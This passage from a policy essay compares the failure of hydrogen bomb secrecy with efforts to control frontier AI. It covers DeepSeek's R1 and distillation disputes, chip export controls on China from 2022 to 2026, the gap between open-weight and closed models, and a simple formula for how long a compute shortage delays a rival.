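Other laboratories were also trying to combine language models with reinforcement learning. The investment firm Sequoia Capital's *Teaching LLMs to Reason Better by Thinking Longer*, an interview with three of the o1 researchers, describes this as "a holy grail for many leading AI labs". Merton's conditions for a nearly inevitable discovery seem to have held in 2024, so it is less surprising that laboratories made the discovery at nearly the same time, and there is less need to explain it by theft.

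Researchers changing jobs could also have spread the method. Britain's early knowledge of the hydrogen bomb's two stages may have come from old colleagues at Los Alamos, and AI researchers change employers far more often than weapon designers did. But no public evidence shows that anyone took the method from OpenAI to DeepSeek. At least five of R1's authors had left DeepSeek by the time it updated the paper, but their departures matter less because the company had published its method.

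The most serious challenge to the claim that DeepSeek developed its reasoning model independently is the accusation of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The technique is ordinary. DeepSeek used it to make six smaller reasoning models by training existing models from Alibaba and Meta on about 800,000 examples it had prepared for R1. Disputes arise when a company trains on the outputs of a competitor's model without permission.

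In January 2025, according to media reports that Gibney cites, researchers at OpenAI thought DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told Nature's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from those models. But it acknowledged that its base model had learned from web pages, some of which contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", and that the model might have picked up knowledge from them indirectly.

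Most of the public evidence supports DeepSeek on the main point. OpenAI had hidden o1's raw reasoning, so there was little of it to copy. DeepSeek says its base model's knowledge ends in July 2024, two months before OpenAI announced o1, so any OpenAI text in it should have come from older models that were much worse at reasoning. R1-Zero then made nearly all of its progress in mathematics without worked examples. Sun called DeepSeek's reply "as convincing as what we could see in any publication".

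Lewis Tunstall, a referee from the AI company Hugging Face, could not be certain that DeepSeek had used no OpenAI examples, but he thought other laboratories' attempts to repeat the work suggested that it had not needed them. He did not mention to Gibney that most recent base models have learned from web pages that contain AI-generated text. Repeating DeepSeek's method on these models therefore cannot show how well it would have worked without that text. DeepSeek has also not released its training data, so outsiders cannot check the examples it used for R1.

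DeepSeek probably worked out the method itself, but it had a strong hint from OpenAI and a base model that had benefited somewhat from OpenAI's earlier products. That makes R1 about as independent as the British hydrogen bomb, whose designers also knew the general idea and had some debris from foreign tests to study.

OpenAI gained at least four months by not publishing. Rivals needed a little over four months from the announcement, and OpenAI must have had a working method for some time before that. The full gain is harder to determine, because nobody outside OpenAI can date the discovery behind o1 the way historians can date the American discovery of the staged design.

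### Accusations of distillation in 2026

By 2026 the dispute was no longer mainly about R1. In October Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, reported industrial-scale attempts to distil them, alleging that others were sending large volumes of requests to extract Claude's reasoning and abilities. It also changed its service to make this harder, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (2026).

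Anthropic competes with the companies that would gain from distillation, so its word alone is weak evidence. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) provides better evidence. Its reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output to train Chinese ones. Much of this evidence comes from the developers and researchers themselves. It shows that the practice is widespread, but not how much it contributed to the ability of any leading Chinese model.

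The American government had done little about distillation by the middle of October. There had been talk of putting Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive controlled American goods. Zhou reported that the allegations had led to no such listing and that the executive branch had issued no comprehensive policy. The government relied instead on the companies' technical defences, limits on government purchases of Chinese models, and support for American open-weight models.

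Those defences may be having some effect. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reported in late November that tighter blocks at OpenAI and Anthropic and new American restrictions on overseas data centres were delaying Chinese models such as Z.AI's GLM-5.5. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* described both measures as targeting tactics that Chinese developers had long relied on.

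If the blocks are causing delays, some Chinese developers relied more on the output of American models in 2026 than DeepSeek appears to have done for R1. But the blocks and the data-centre rule tightened at about the same time, so it is hard to tell which is responsible for any delays. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) relied on unnamed sources, and companies that miss release dates have an obvious incentive to blame US restrictions.

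In the history of the bomb, the nearest equivalent to distillation is debris analysis, since in both cases a rival learns from what the finished product gives off. Hiding the chain of thought is a little like testing underground. But a test released its debris once, whereas a commercial model produces new output for every customer, in response to questions the customer chooses. Distillation can also pass on part of an ability to people who never learn how the original developer produced it, while debris could at best help physicists understand a design they still had to build. A company that relied on distillation alone, however, would presumably stay behind the model it was copying.

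### The recording device at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accuse of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The charge is intercepting spoken communications or trying to, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), which summarises the Justice Department's press release. Company staff found the device at the end of September, about two days after OpenAI believes someone installed it. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that officials say the device was meant to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology. The engineer is presumed innocent, and the defence has asked the public to withhold judgment.

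TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026) reported that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had reached its model weights. If the accusation is true, the employee was seeking knowledge rather than the weights. Executives might discuss which methods are working, what the next model can do and which projects the company has dropped. Knowing about the dropped projects could be especially useful to a competitor. Fuchs never had the chance to tell Moscow that the classical Super had failed, and Zel'dovich's group lost years as a result.

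One unproven case is too little evidence to estimate how often people steal training methods, and the lack of other public cases is only weak evidence that theft is rare. Outsiders did not learn until the 1990s what Fuchs had handed over in 1948, so the public might not yet know if someone took a method from an American laboratory in 2024.

### Anthropic's redactions

The United States made hydrogen bomb research secret by law, but no equivalent law covers how companies train AI models. Each laboratory therefore decides what to publish. DeepSeek published a good deal, while the American companies have become more guarded, even with outsiders they invite to examine their work.

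In autumn 2026 Anthropic gave METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, access to internal data so that it could judge how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published report, but METR could disclose any removals and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. The report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), appeared on 5 November without most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

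The explanation is plausible. An account of how a laboratory uses AI to improve its research could help a competitor more than a single training recipe would, because the competitor could apply it to many projects. *Lock Down the Labs* had made a similar point about the value of secret training methods. But Anthropic also benefits commercially from keeping its competitors behind, and outsiders cannot tell whether a given redaction protects a dangerous capability or the company's business.

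The arrangement still let METR publish its main conclusions about risk. But readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust, and METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence was open to more than one interpretation. Tunstall had raised this problem when he welcomed DeepSeek's decision to submit R1 to peer review, saying that it is very hard to judge whether models pose risks if their developers do not share a large part of their process.

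Even with the redactions, competitors could also read METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR estimated that most of this increase in speed probably came from AI helping with the research. That gives other laboratories a good reason to try to do the same, even though they may not know how Anthropic did it.

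## Chip export controls on China, 2022 to 2026

A laboratory needs a great deal of compute to speed up its research with AI, as Anthropic has done. Since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep compute from Chinese companies by restricting exports of advanced chips and the machines that make them. These controls restrict a physical input, as the controls on fissile material do.

### Chips as the scarce input

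Training a large model takes an enormous number of simple multiplications, and an AI chip can do many thousands of them at once. Developers link thousands of these chips together and run them for weeks. They need more chips to try out new methods and to answer customers' questions. Reasoning models have increased the number needed for answering questions, because they write a long chain of thought before each answer. A company that is short of chips may still be able to train one good model, but it will have to run fewer experiments or serve fewer customers.

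Very few companies can supply the chips. The American company Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the best ones. TSMC relies on lithography machines that print the circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes them. The United States claims authority over chips made abroad with American technology, so its rules cover TSMC's products. The supply of chips is easier to control than the Franck Report expected the supply of uranium to be, at least while ASML has no competitor.

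AI chips are harder to guard, though, because Nvidia sells them by the million as ordinary commercial goods, and a customer can use them over the internet from another continent.

### The rules in order

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | First licence requirements for advanced chips and chipmaking equipment |
| November 2023 | Wider limits take effect and cover chips that Nvidia had designed for China |
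| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule announced, with licences for chips worldwide |
| April to July 2025 | Sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China stopped, then allowed again |
| May 2025 | Government says it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the stronger H200 |
| November 2026 | Licences for overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies |

The 2022 rules covered chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and the speed at which they exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which computed as fast as its best chip but exchanged data more slowly. It could legally sell the H800 in China for about a year, and DeepSeek used H800s to train R1. The 2023 rules also covered the H800, but Chinese companies kept the ones they had. A licence requirement also began in November 2023 for companies headquartered in China, wherever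 they operate, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes export rules, announced the Biden administration's most ambitious rule a week before the administration left office. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* describes a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips and another for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule.

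That announcement caused confusion about older requirements. Quartz (2026) reported questions about whether Chinese AI companies had used subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia to acquire Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, without the necessary licences. On 31 May 2026 BIS said in guidance that the 2023 requirement had remained in force throughout.

Meanwhile the administration was loosening the limits on direct sales. Nvidia had designed the weaker H20 chip to comply with the 2023 rules. The H200 is much stronger, and until January 2026 BIS presumed it would refuse any application to sell it to China. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, an article by a data-centre contractor, lists the new terms, including a 25 per cent tariff and a cap on volume. The rule itself also required an independent laboratory to check each shipment before it left the United States.

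The administration then approved very large chip sales to Chinese companies, according to documents described in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026). But Nvidia has stopped selling H200s under these licences and has told investors to expect no revenue from China (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Nvidia still earned $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips.

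### Remote use

For most of this period, a Chinese company could lawfully use chips remotely even if it could not lawfully import them. BIS had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that its export rules did not cover providing computing power over the internet, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. By early 2026 the House of Representatives had voted 369 to 22 for a bill to close this gap, but BIS issued an interim final rule on remote access before the bill became law.

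The BIS rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence for advanced chips if the exporter knows that a data centre, in any country, will use them to provide a significant amount of compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure based on a chip's speed and the precision of its arithmetic. That equals roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. DeepSeek reported training its V3 base model on 2,048 H800s, which have the same rating, so the threshold is a little over a third of the capacity used to train V3.

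The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS thinks companies there might pass chips on. Most American companies operating in those countries are exempt. BIS (2026) said it wanted to bring remote access into line with existing controls on physical shipments.

Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence, so the full effect is still to come. Some early signs have appeared. The Business Times reported that Asian data centres were approaching American clients to replace Chinese demand, and that the hourly cost of using an Nvidia B300 chip had fallen from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19, though this 7 per cent drop could have other causes.

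### What Congress is deciding

An administration can rewrite or ignore a BIS rule, as events in 2025 showed. Members of both parties now want to put tighter limits in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. They began adding three export-control measures to the bill in July 2026, and the Chinese government objected that these threatened global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

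The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. It would also restrict remote use. The Chip Security Act would require companies to track exported chips or monitor their inventories. The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment by ASML and Tokyo Electron of Japan, and ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China. Allied governments would have 150 days to bring their own controls into line.

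On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed to attach them to the defence bill. Leaders expected to release the final text within days, but both chambers still have to pass it. A similar measure was dropped from the defence bill a year earlier after Nvidia lobbied against it.

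### How far behind the Chinese models are

The best published measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese and the leading closed ones are American, so this is a reasonable substitute for a direct comparison of Chinese and American models.

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into one score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, uses a different combined score, the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. He measures the time from the first day a publicly available closed model reached a given score to the day the weights of a model that matched it became public. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR data to compare the length of tasks models can complete. Two other estimates are narrower. *How far behind are open models?* (May 2026)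 separates benchmarks with public questions from those with private ones, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers only cybersecurity.

| Source | What it measures | Open-weight gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Combined score, average from January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, when its weights came out on 4 November 2026 | 64 days |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
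| Mozilla | Length of task | about 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model, matched the score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached at the start of September. Raschka's current gap grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. His two figures differ only because 29 days passed between them. The smaller figure would be 52 days if counted from 23 October, when Moonshot first released the model.

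The private benchmarks are probably a better guide to real ability, because developers can tune a model to a public test, or the test's questions can end up in the training data. The gap on these private tests was well over half a year in May, about twice what the combined scores suggest. The cybersecurity figure also matters more than an average if the controls are meant to keep dangerous abilities from a rival.

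The gap might also be smaller, because a comparison limited to open-weight models leaves out Alibaba's Qwen4-Max. Alibaba launched it in November and said it rivalled the best American models, but did not release the weights. The comparison also leaves out unreleased models. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier in private, and the leading American companies have stronger models than the ones they sell.

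It is hard to say whether the gap is growing. *How far behind are open models?* found that it was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses an index from Artificial Analysis, found that it was widest in December 2024, at nearly ten months, and had shrunk to between two and three and a half months by mid-2026. The ten-month figure is for DeepSeek's V3, which was not a reasoning model. Epoch AI's estimate of the average gap rose from three months to four. The results also depend on the choice of benchmarks, and SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, divides the history into eras and uses different benchmarks for each.

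The same lag in months can also mean a larger gap in ability when progress speeds up. METR estimated that progress on well-specified tasks has doubled in speed for Anthropic's models. If that is true of the frontier in general, a model three months behind now is about as far behind in ability as a model six months behind used to be.

### What the laboratories say they lack

Some of the best evidence that the controls cause delay comes from Chinese developers. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. When DeepSeek released its V3.2 model in December 2025, its researchers wrote that the model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because they had trained it with less compute. A laboratory has little to gain from admitting such a weakness in a technical report, although it may prefer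 to blame a shortage of chips rather than its own choices.

In November 2026, people familiar with Moonshot told The Business Times that the gap between the company's major releases could grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas compute. Z.AI had reportedly hoped to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), by the end of the year, but the new rule could delay it until 2027. Both delays are forecasts, and Moonshot's assumes the worst case, since BIS can still grant licences.

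If Moonshot released a new model every year instead of every six months, its average gap behind the frontier would grow by about three months, not the full six. This assumes that each model comes out two months behind the frontier, as Kimi K3.1 Pro did, and that the gap then grows until the next release. The gap would average five months with six months between releases and eight months with a year between them. The increase would be larger if less compute also made each new model weaker. The gap for China as a whole would grow less, because other companies release models in between. In late November, Ahmed (2026) estimated in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months.

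Estimates of total compute also suggest that China has a shortage. A 2025 survey led by Konstantin Pilz found that about three-quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it tracked was in the United States and 15 per cent was in China. But it counted machines by location, so chips that a Chinese company rented in Malaysia did not count as Chinese. Introl, a contractor, reports on its blog that the gap in compute has widened under the controls, which is plausible, but the blog is not strong evidence.

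Z.AI responded to the shortage by trying to get more out of a smaller model. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and said a new design let the new model perform as well as models three or four times that size. If Z.AI is right, better methods can make up for some of the missing chips. American companies, which have more chips, can adopt such methods too.

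### Smuggled chips

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, testified under oath to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he said, according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). He denied that Nvidia had knowingly broken the rules. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Nvidia and the Justice Department are investigating whether Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, sent chips to China. Nvidia says it has found no proof, but that Megaspeed blocked some of its attempts to inspect shipments. The Commerce Department has placed restrictions on seven Asian companies, according to Nash.

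At least one large case has led to a conviction. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips that they had exported or tried to export. The same day, President Trump announced that China could buy H200s legally.

Court cases show only the smuggling that investigators catch, so they give a minimum for the total. Huang's testimony is useful because he had a strong incentive to play the problem down, but he gave the committee no total. Until November 2026, Chinese companies could also get a lot of compute legally by renting it abroad, so smuggling may not have been the largest gap in the controls.

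### Chips made in China

Huawei designs AI chips, and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes them with older machines because the Netherlands has never let ASML sell its extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to China. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Kessler's job was to defend the controls, and his estimate is now old, but it was far below the number Chinese developers wanted. In November 2026 Ahmed still listed immature chips and chip software among the difficulties facing Chinese laboratories.

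China is trying to remove the bottleneck by building its own extreme ultraviolet machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype in Shenzhen. It had not yet made working chips, and people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for that. Gernot Zippe's centrifuges spread in much the same way, through people who had worked on the technology elsewhere. If the Reuters report is right, the chip controls might last only a few more years in their present form, although China would need far more than one prototype to match TSMC's output.

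The controls have probably sped up China's effort to make its own AI chips by giving Chinese companies a reason to buy domestic ones, even though they are worse than Nvidia's. The Chinese government has also discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20, after Washington allowed its sale again in 2025. The United States therefore faces a tradeoff it never faced with the bomb, because restricting chip sales slows China's laboratories now but helps its chipmakers later. The MATCH Act is an attempt to avoid this tradeoff by holding back the chipmakers as well.

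### Why a gap does not show what caused it

Amazon released the weights of Ergo, the best American open-weight model, on 1 December. Two days later, Raschka found it 177 days behind the frontier, almost twice as far behind as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. No export control stops Amazon from buying Nvidia chips, and it also designs its own. A company can evidently fall six months behind for reasons unrelated to chip access, such as how much it spends on training or how good its researchers are. Some of Moonshot's gap must have similar causes.

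Before October 2022, a Chinese laboratory could buy any chip it could afford, and American companies were ahead then too. Measuring the effect of the controls would require knowing how far behind China would be today without them, which nobody can observe. Even a simple comparison of the years before and after each rule isn't possible, because people disagree about whether the gap has grown.

A small gap is not evidence that the controls failed, either. Chinese laboratories had H800s bought during the year when they were legal, rented compute abroad, and bought or smuggled other chips. They could also narrow the gap by distillation, which takes much less compute than making the same advances independently. The gap was therefore measured under leaky controls, and it is weak evidence of how tight ones would work. Models trained after February 2027 should be a better test, though the blocks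 on distillation will complicate the comparison.

A shortage of chips may do most of its harm in ways that a comparison of the best models does not capture. A laboratory can put most of its chips into one flagship model and leave fewer for experiments and customers, and the model's benchmark scores will not reflect those cuts. The harm would appear later, as slower progress or as limits on how widely Chinese companies could use AI at home and sell it abroad.

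### Open-weight releases

The controls restrict the means of training a model, but anyone can download an open-weight model. When Amazon released Ergo, developers in China got a model as good as the best one an American company sold in June, without using any chips to train it. Ergo probably makes little difference to Moonshot, which already has a better model. It could matter more to a country or group that could not train one itself.

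The United States has no export rule to prevent this. The Diffusion Rule covered only closed weights, and the rule of November 2026 formally withdrew that control. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Such a ban could stop only releases subject to American law, and the strongest open-weight model comes from Beijing.

Chip controls can still limit a company that has downloaded a model's weights, because running a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro for millions of customers takes a great many chips. The company also can't learn from the weights how to train the next model. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with a full account of its training data.

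## Whether the hydrogen bomb shows that AI controls must fail

Four countries reached the staged design despite American secrecy, and DeepSeek probably worked out for itself how to train a reasoning model. Whether controls on AI must fail as well depends on how closely frontier AI resembles the hydrogen bomb. Training methods resemble the staged design fairly closely. Chips resemble fissile material less closely, and the weights of a trained model have no close counterpart in the bomb's history.

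### The five requirements

| Requirement | Hydrogen bomb | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | Secret until 1979 | Largely public, though companies keep their newest methods to themselves |
| Proof of possibility | A test that other governments could detect | A product that anyone can try |
| Tacit knowledge | A few dozen experienced designers in government laboratories | Thousands of researchers who can change employers |
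| Scarce inputs | Fissile material | Advanced chips, which companies sell by the million and rent out |
| Will to pay | A few governments | Investors, companies and most governments |

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that governments guarded nuclear technology closely even though the basic physics was public, whereas AI research is international and widely held. The contrast has narrowed since then, because the leading American companies now publish much less. But a company that withholds its research cannot stop a competitor from publishing, as DeepSeek did.

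Proof that something is possible also spreads more easily in AI. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) explains why such proof was so valuable in the 1940s. Nobody knew whether an atomic bomb would take years or decades, or roughly what it would cost. A government could spend a fortune and get nothing, as in an auction where every bidder pays but only the winner takes the prize. Learning that the bomb worked removed much of that risk. An AI company reduces the same kind of risk for its competitors whenever it releases a model. The uncertainty remains only for abilities that nobody has demonstrated, so a laboratory that secretly achieved one would still be withholding valuable information.

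AI skills spread faster than weapon designers' skills did, and a team may now get some of them by downloading a strong open-weight model. Models already do a growing share of the programming and research at the leading laboratories, so a downloaded model can help a team build its next model. It is unclear how far this makes up for a lack of experienced people.

AI looks most like the bomb in its reliance on scarce inputs. By the end of the Second World War, the United States and Britain controlled about 90 per cent of the world's high-grade uranium ore, but Ord notes that controlling ore could not have worked for long because low-grade ore is common. Later controls did better by targeting the plants that make fissile material. Chip controls likewise target the factories and their machines, since the raw materials are widely available.

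The biggest difference may be that most countries never wanted a nuclear weapon, while almost every government and large company wants AI. Controls on AI therefore can't rely on the same lack of interest.

### Copying, commerce and falling costs

In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, which includes *Lock Down the Labs*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner compares stealing a model's weights to the Nazis getting an exact duplicate of every atomic bomb at Los Alamos. The comparison is a little too strong, because each copy of a model needs chips to run. But the thief avoids the whole cost of training, and the owner can never be sure of recovering every copy.

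AI is also a commercial technology with thousands of ordinary uses. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) contrasts state control of nuclear technology with AI's development by private firms, and notes that no international mechanism governs those firms. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists observed that AI development already involved tens of firms and countries in 2024, and preferred shared norms to a lockdown. Most of these firms make money by letting as many people as possible use their models. They therefore have a financial interest in loosening controls on AI, which was hardly a problem with the staged design.

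Delaying other countries is also more useful in AI than it was with the bomb, for two reasons. AI Frontiers argues that a country's first nuclear weapon changes its position at once, whereas AI's strategic value rises gradually. Zaidi and Dafoe add that more nuclear weapons bring little advantage once a country can be sure of striking back after an attack, and they see no such plateau for AI. France became a full nuclear power despite reaching the hydrogen bomb almost sixteen years after the United States. A country sixteen years behind in AI would be in a far weaker position, and even one year might matter.

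The compute needed for any given AI ability keeps falling as methods improve, whereas a bomb needs a minimum amount of fissile material however good its designers are. Zippe's centrifuge made the material cheaper to produce but did not remove the need for it. An AI ability may also require some minimum amount of compute, but nobody knows how much.

According to *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a nuclear-style regime may suit AI that poses serious risks, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that governments can monitor. A frontier model meets these conditions when it is new. A few years later, a small company may be able to train an equally capable model, which would be just as dangerous but much harder to monitor.

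Nuclear history can still be useful for thinking about AI despite these differences. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw on it and found that much of its value does not depend on close similarity. Researchers borrow concepts such as deterrence, learn from policies that failed, and cite the bold plans of the 1940s to show that governments have taken such ideas seriously before. The review included only works that use nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, so the sample probably favours people who find the analogy helpful. But the distinction between uses that require close similarity and uses that don't is sound. Predicting that AI controls will fail because nuclear secrecy failed requires the two cases to be alike, so their differences count against that inference.

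### How long a shortage of compute lasts

A simple formula gives a rough idea of how long a control on compute can delay a rival. Suppose a leading laboratory has just enough compute to train a model with a certain ability, and a rival has 1/*k* as much. Each year, better methods divide the compute needed for that ability by *a*, and the rival's stock of compute grows by a factor of *b*. After *t* years the rival has *b*ᵗ/*k* of the leader's original compute and needs 1/*a*ᵗ of it. The rival reaches the ability when these are equal, that is, when (*ab*)ᵗ = *k*. The delay in years is therefore:

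*t* = ln *k* / ln(*ab*)

If the leader has ten times as much compute as the rival, the requirement falls by a factor of three each year, and the rival's stock doubles each year, then the delay is ln 10 / ln 6 years, or about 15 months. If secrecy keeps some of the improvements from the rival, so that its requirement falls by a factor of only 1.5 a year, the delay becomes ln 10 / ln 3 years, or about 25 months.

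The formula assumes that compute is the rival's only obstacle and that both sides devote the same share of their compute to training. It also assumes that both start with the same methods and that *a* and *b* stay constant. Theft, distillation or rented chips would shorten the delay, and a lack of skill or data would lengthen it.

The estimates of *a* and *b* are a year or two old. Situational Awareness put efficiency gains at about half an order of magnitude a year, which makes *a* about 3.2. In the survey led by Konstantin Pilz, *k* is about 5 for the United States and China, and the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months, or grew about 2.5 times a year. China may not have kept that pace under the chip controls, so the table includes a slower case.

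| Case | *k* | *a* | *b* | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 10 | 3 | 2 | 15 months |
| Worked example with secrecy | 10 | 1.5 | 2 | 25 months |
| Published estimates | 5 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 9 months |
| Slower growth in the rival's compute | 5 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 12 months |
| Methods improving twice as fast | 5 | 10 | 2.5 | 6 months |

The last row is a guess based on METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed. If better methods explained the whole doubling, and everyone had them, two years of efficiency gains would now take one, and *a* would be about 10. If Anthropic kept those methods to itself, *a* would stay lower for its rivals.

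The formula's result of nine months is close to the gap of eight to ten months that researchers measured on private benchmarks in May 2026, but well above the three or four months on combined scores. The agreement with the private benchmarks may be partly luck, because the formula compares two countries' total compute, while the benchmarks compare individual models. Distillation could explain some of the difference from the combined scores. The formula is more useful for showing whether a change lengthens or shortens the delay than for predicting its length to the month.

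The worked example also shows how a control can maintain a gap without permanently denying the rival anything. If both sides' compute doubles every year, the rival reaches every ability 15 months after the leader. If the leader's compute triples each year while the rival's doubles, the gap grows by nearly three months a year, but the rival still eventually reaches each ability. To keep the rival from a fixed ability permanently, the leader would have to make *ab* no greater than 1. With *a* at 3, the rival's compute would have to shrink by at least two-thirds every year. A larger initial lead does not help much either, since having a hundred times the rival's compute instead of ten times would only double the delay to 31 months.

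For the bomb, *a* is close to 1 because a weapon needs a minimum amount of fissile material. A country that has none and cannot make any gets no closer to a weapon as knowledge of the physics spreads, so denial is possible at least in principle.

Whether a temporary gap is enough depends on the danger. A lasting one-year lead is valuable to a government that mainly fears a rival's army will have better AI than its own. But if the government fears that a small group will use a model to make a biological weapon, the danger comes from the group having that ability at all, and a lead only gives the government time to prepare.

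### Guarding the methods

Aschenbrenner thinks the United States has concentrated on the wrong control. In Situational Awareness, he estimates that chip controls perhaps triple a Chinese laboratory's computing costs, whereas American laboratories' secret methods could soon be worth a 10- to 100-fold increase in compute. With the values of *a* and *b* from the worked example, a threefold handicap adds about 7 months to a rival's delay, a tenfold handicap adds 15 months, and a hundredfold handicap adds 31 months. If his estimates are right, keeping those methods secret would gain at least twice as much time as restricting chips.

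Critics reply that strict security would slow American research. Aschenbrenner accepts that a company that slows by a tenth may lose ground to its competitors, but says the country is better off with slightly slower progress than with all of it stolen. He also thinks the secrets can be protected, because only dozens of people at a laboratory need to know the details of a given breakthrough. He gives the example of trading firms, which keep secrets that an employee could pass on in an hour.

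Part of Aschenbrenner's forecast has already been tested. He warned that key breakthroughs would leak to China within one or two years, and that without them its laboratories would be stuck. Reinforcement learning for reasoning was the kind of breakthrough he had in mind, and DeepSeek had it by January 2025. But DeepSeek seems to have relied on its own research and OpenAI's public announcement, so better security at OpenAI would probably not have stopped it. Trading firms can also keep secrets more easily, since they don't have to sell a product that competitors can query. Aschenbrenner's case is stronger for methods made up of many small improvements, which a rival would take longer to rediscover than a single idea.

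Ord doubts that even good security would preserve much of a lead. He estimates from the American and British atomic programmes that key ideas would leak between two months and two years after a breakthrough, even from a laboratory as secure as Los Alamos. He was arguing against a plan to build powerful AI first and make it safe just before it reached human-level general intelligence. If rivals are close behind, the leader will have almost no time for safety work at the end, so it has to happen alongside the rest of the research.

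One objection is that only the Soviet Union spied so successfully, and it could recruit from communist circles in the West. Ord concedes this matters, but suggests that a belief in open technology could motivate leaks today. His range for the length of a lead is also very wide by the standards of AI. Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin for safety, but a lead of a month or two would leave none. Both leads fall within Ord's range, so his advice not to rely on a lead is easier to defend than any specific estimate of its length.

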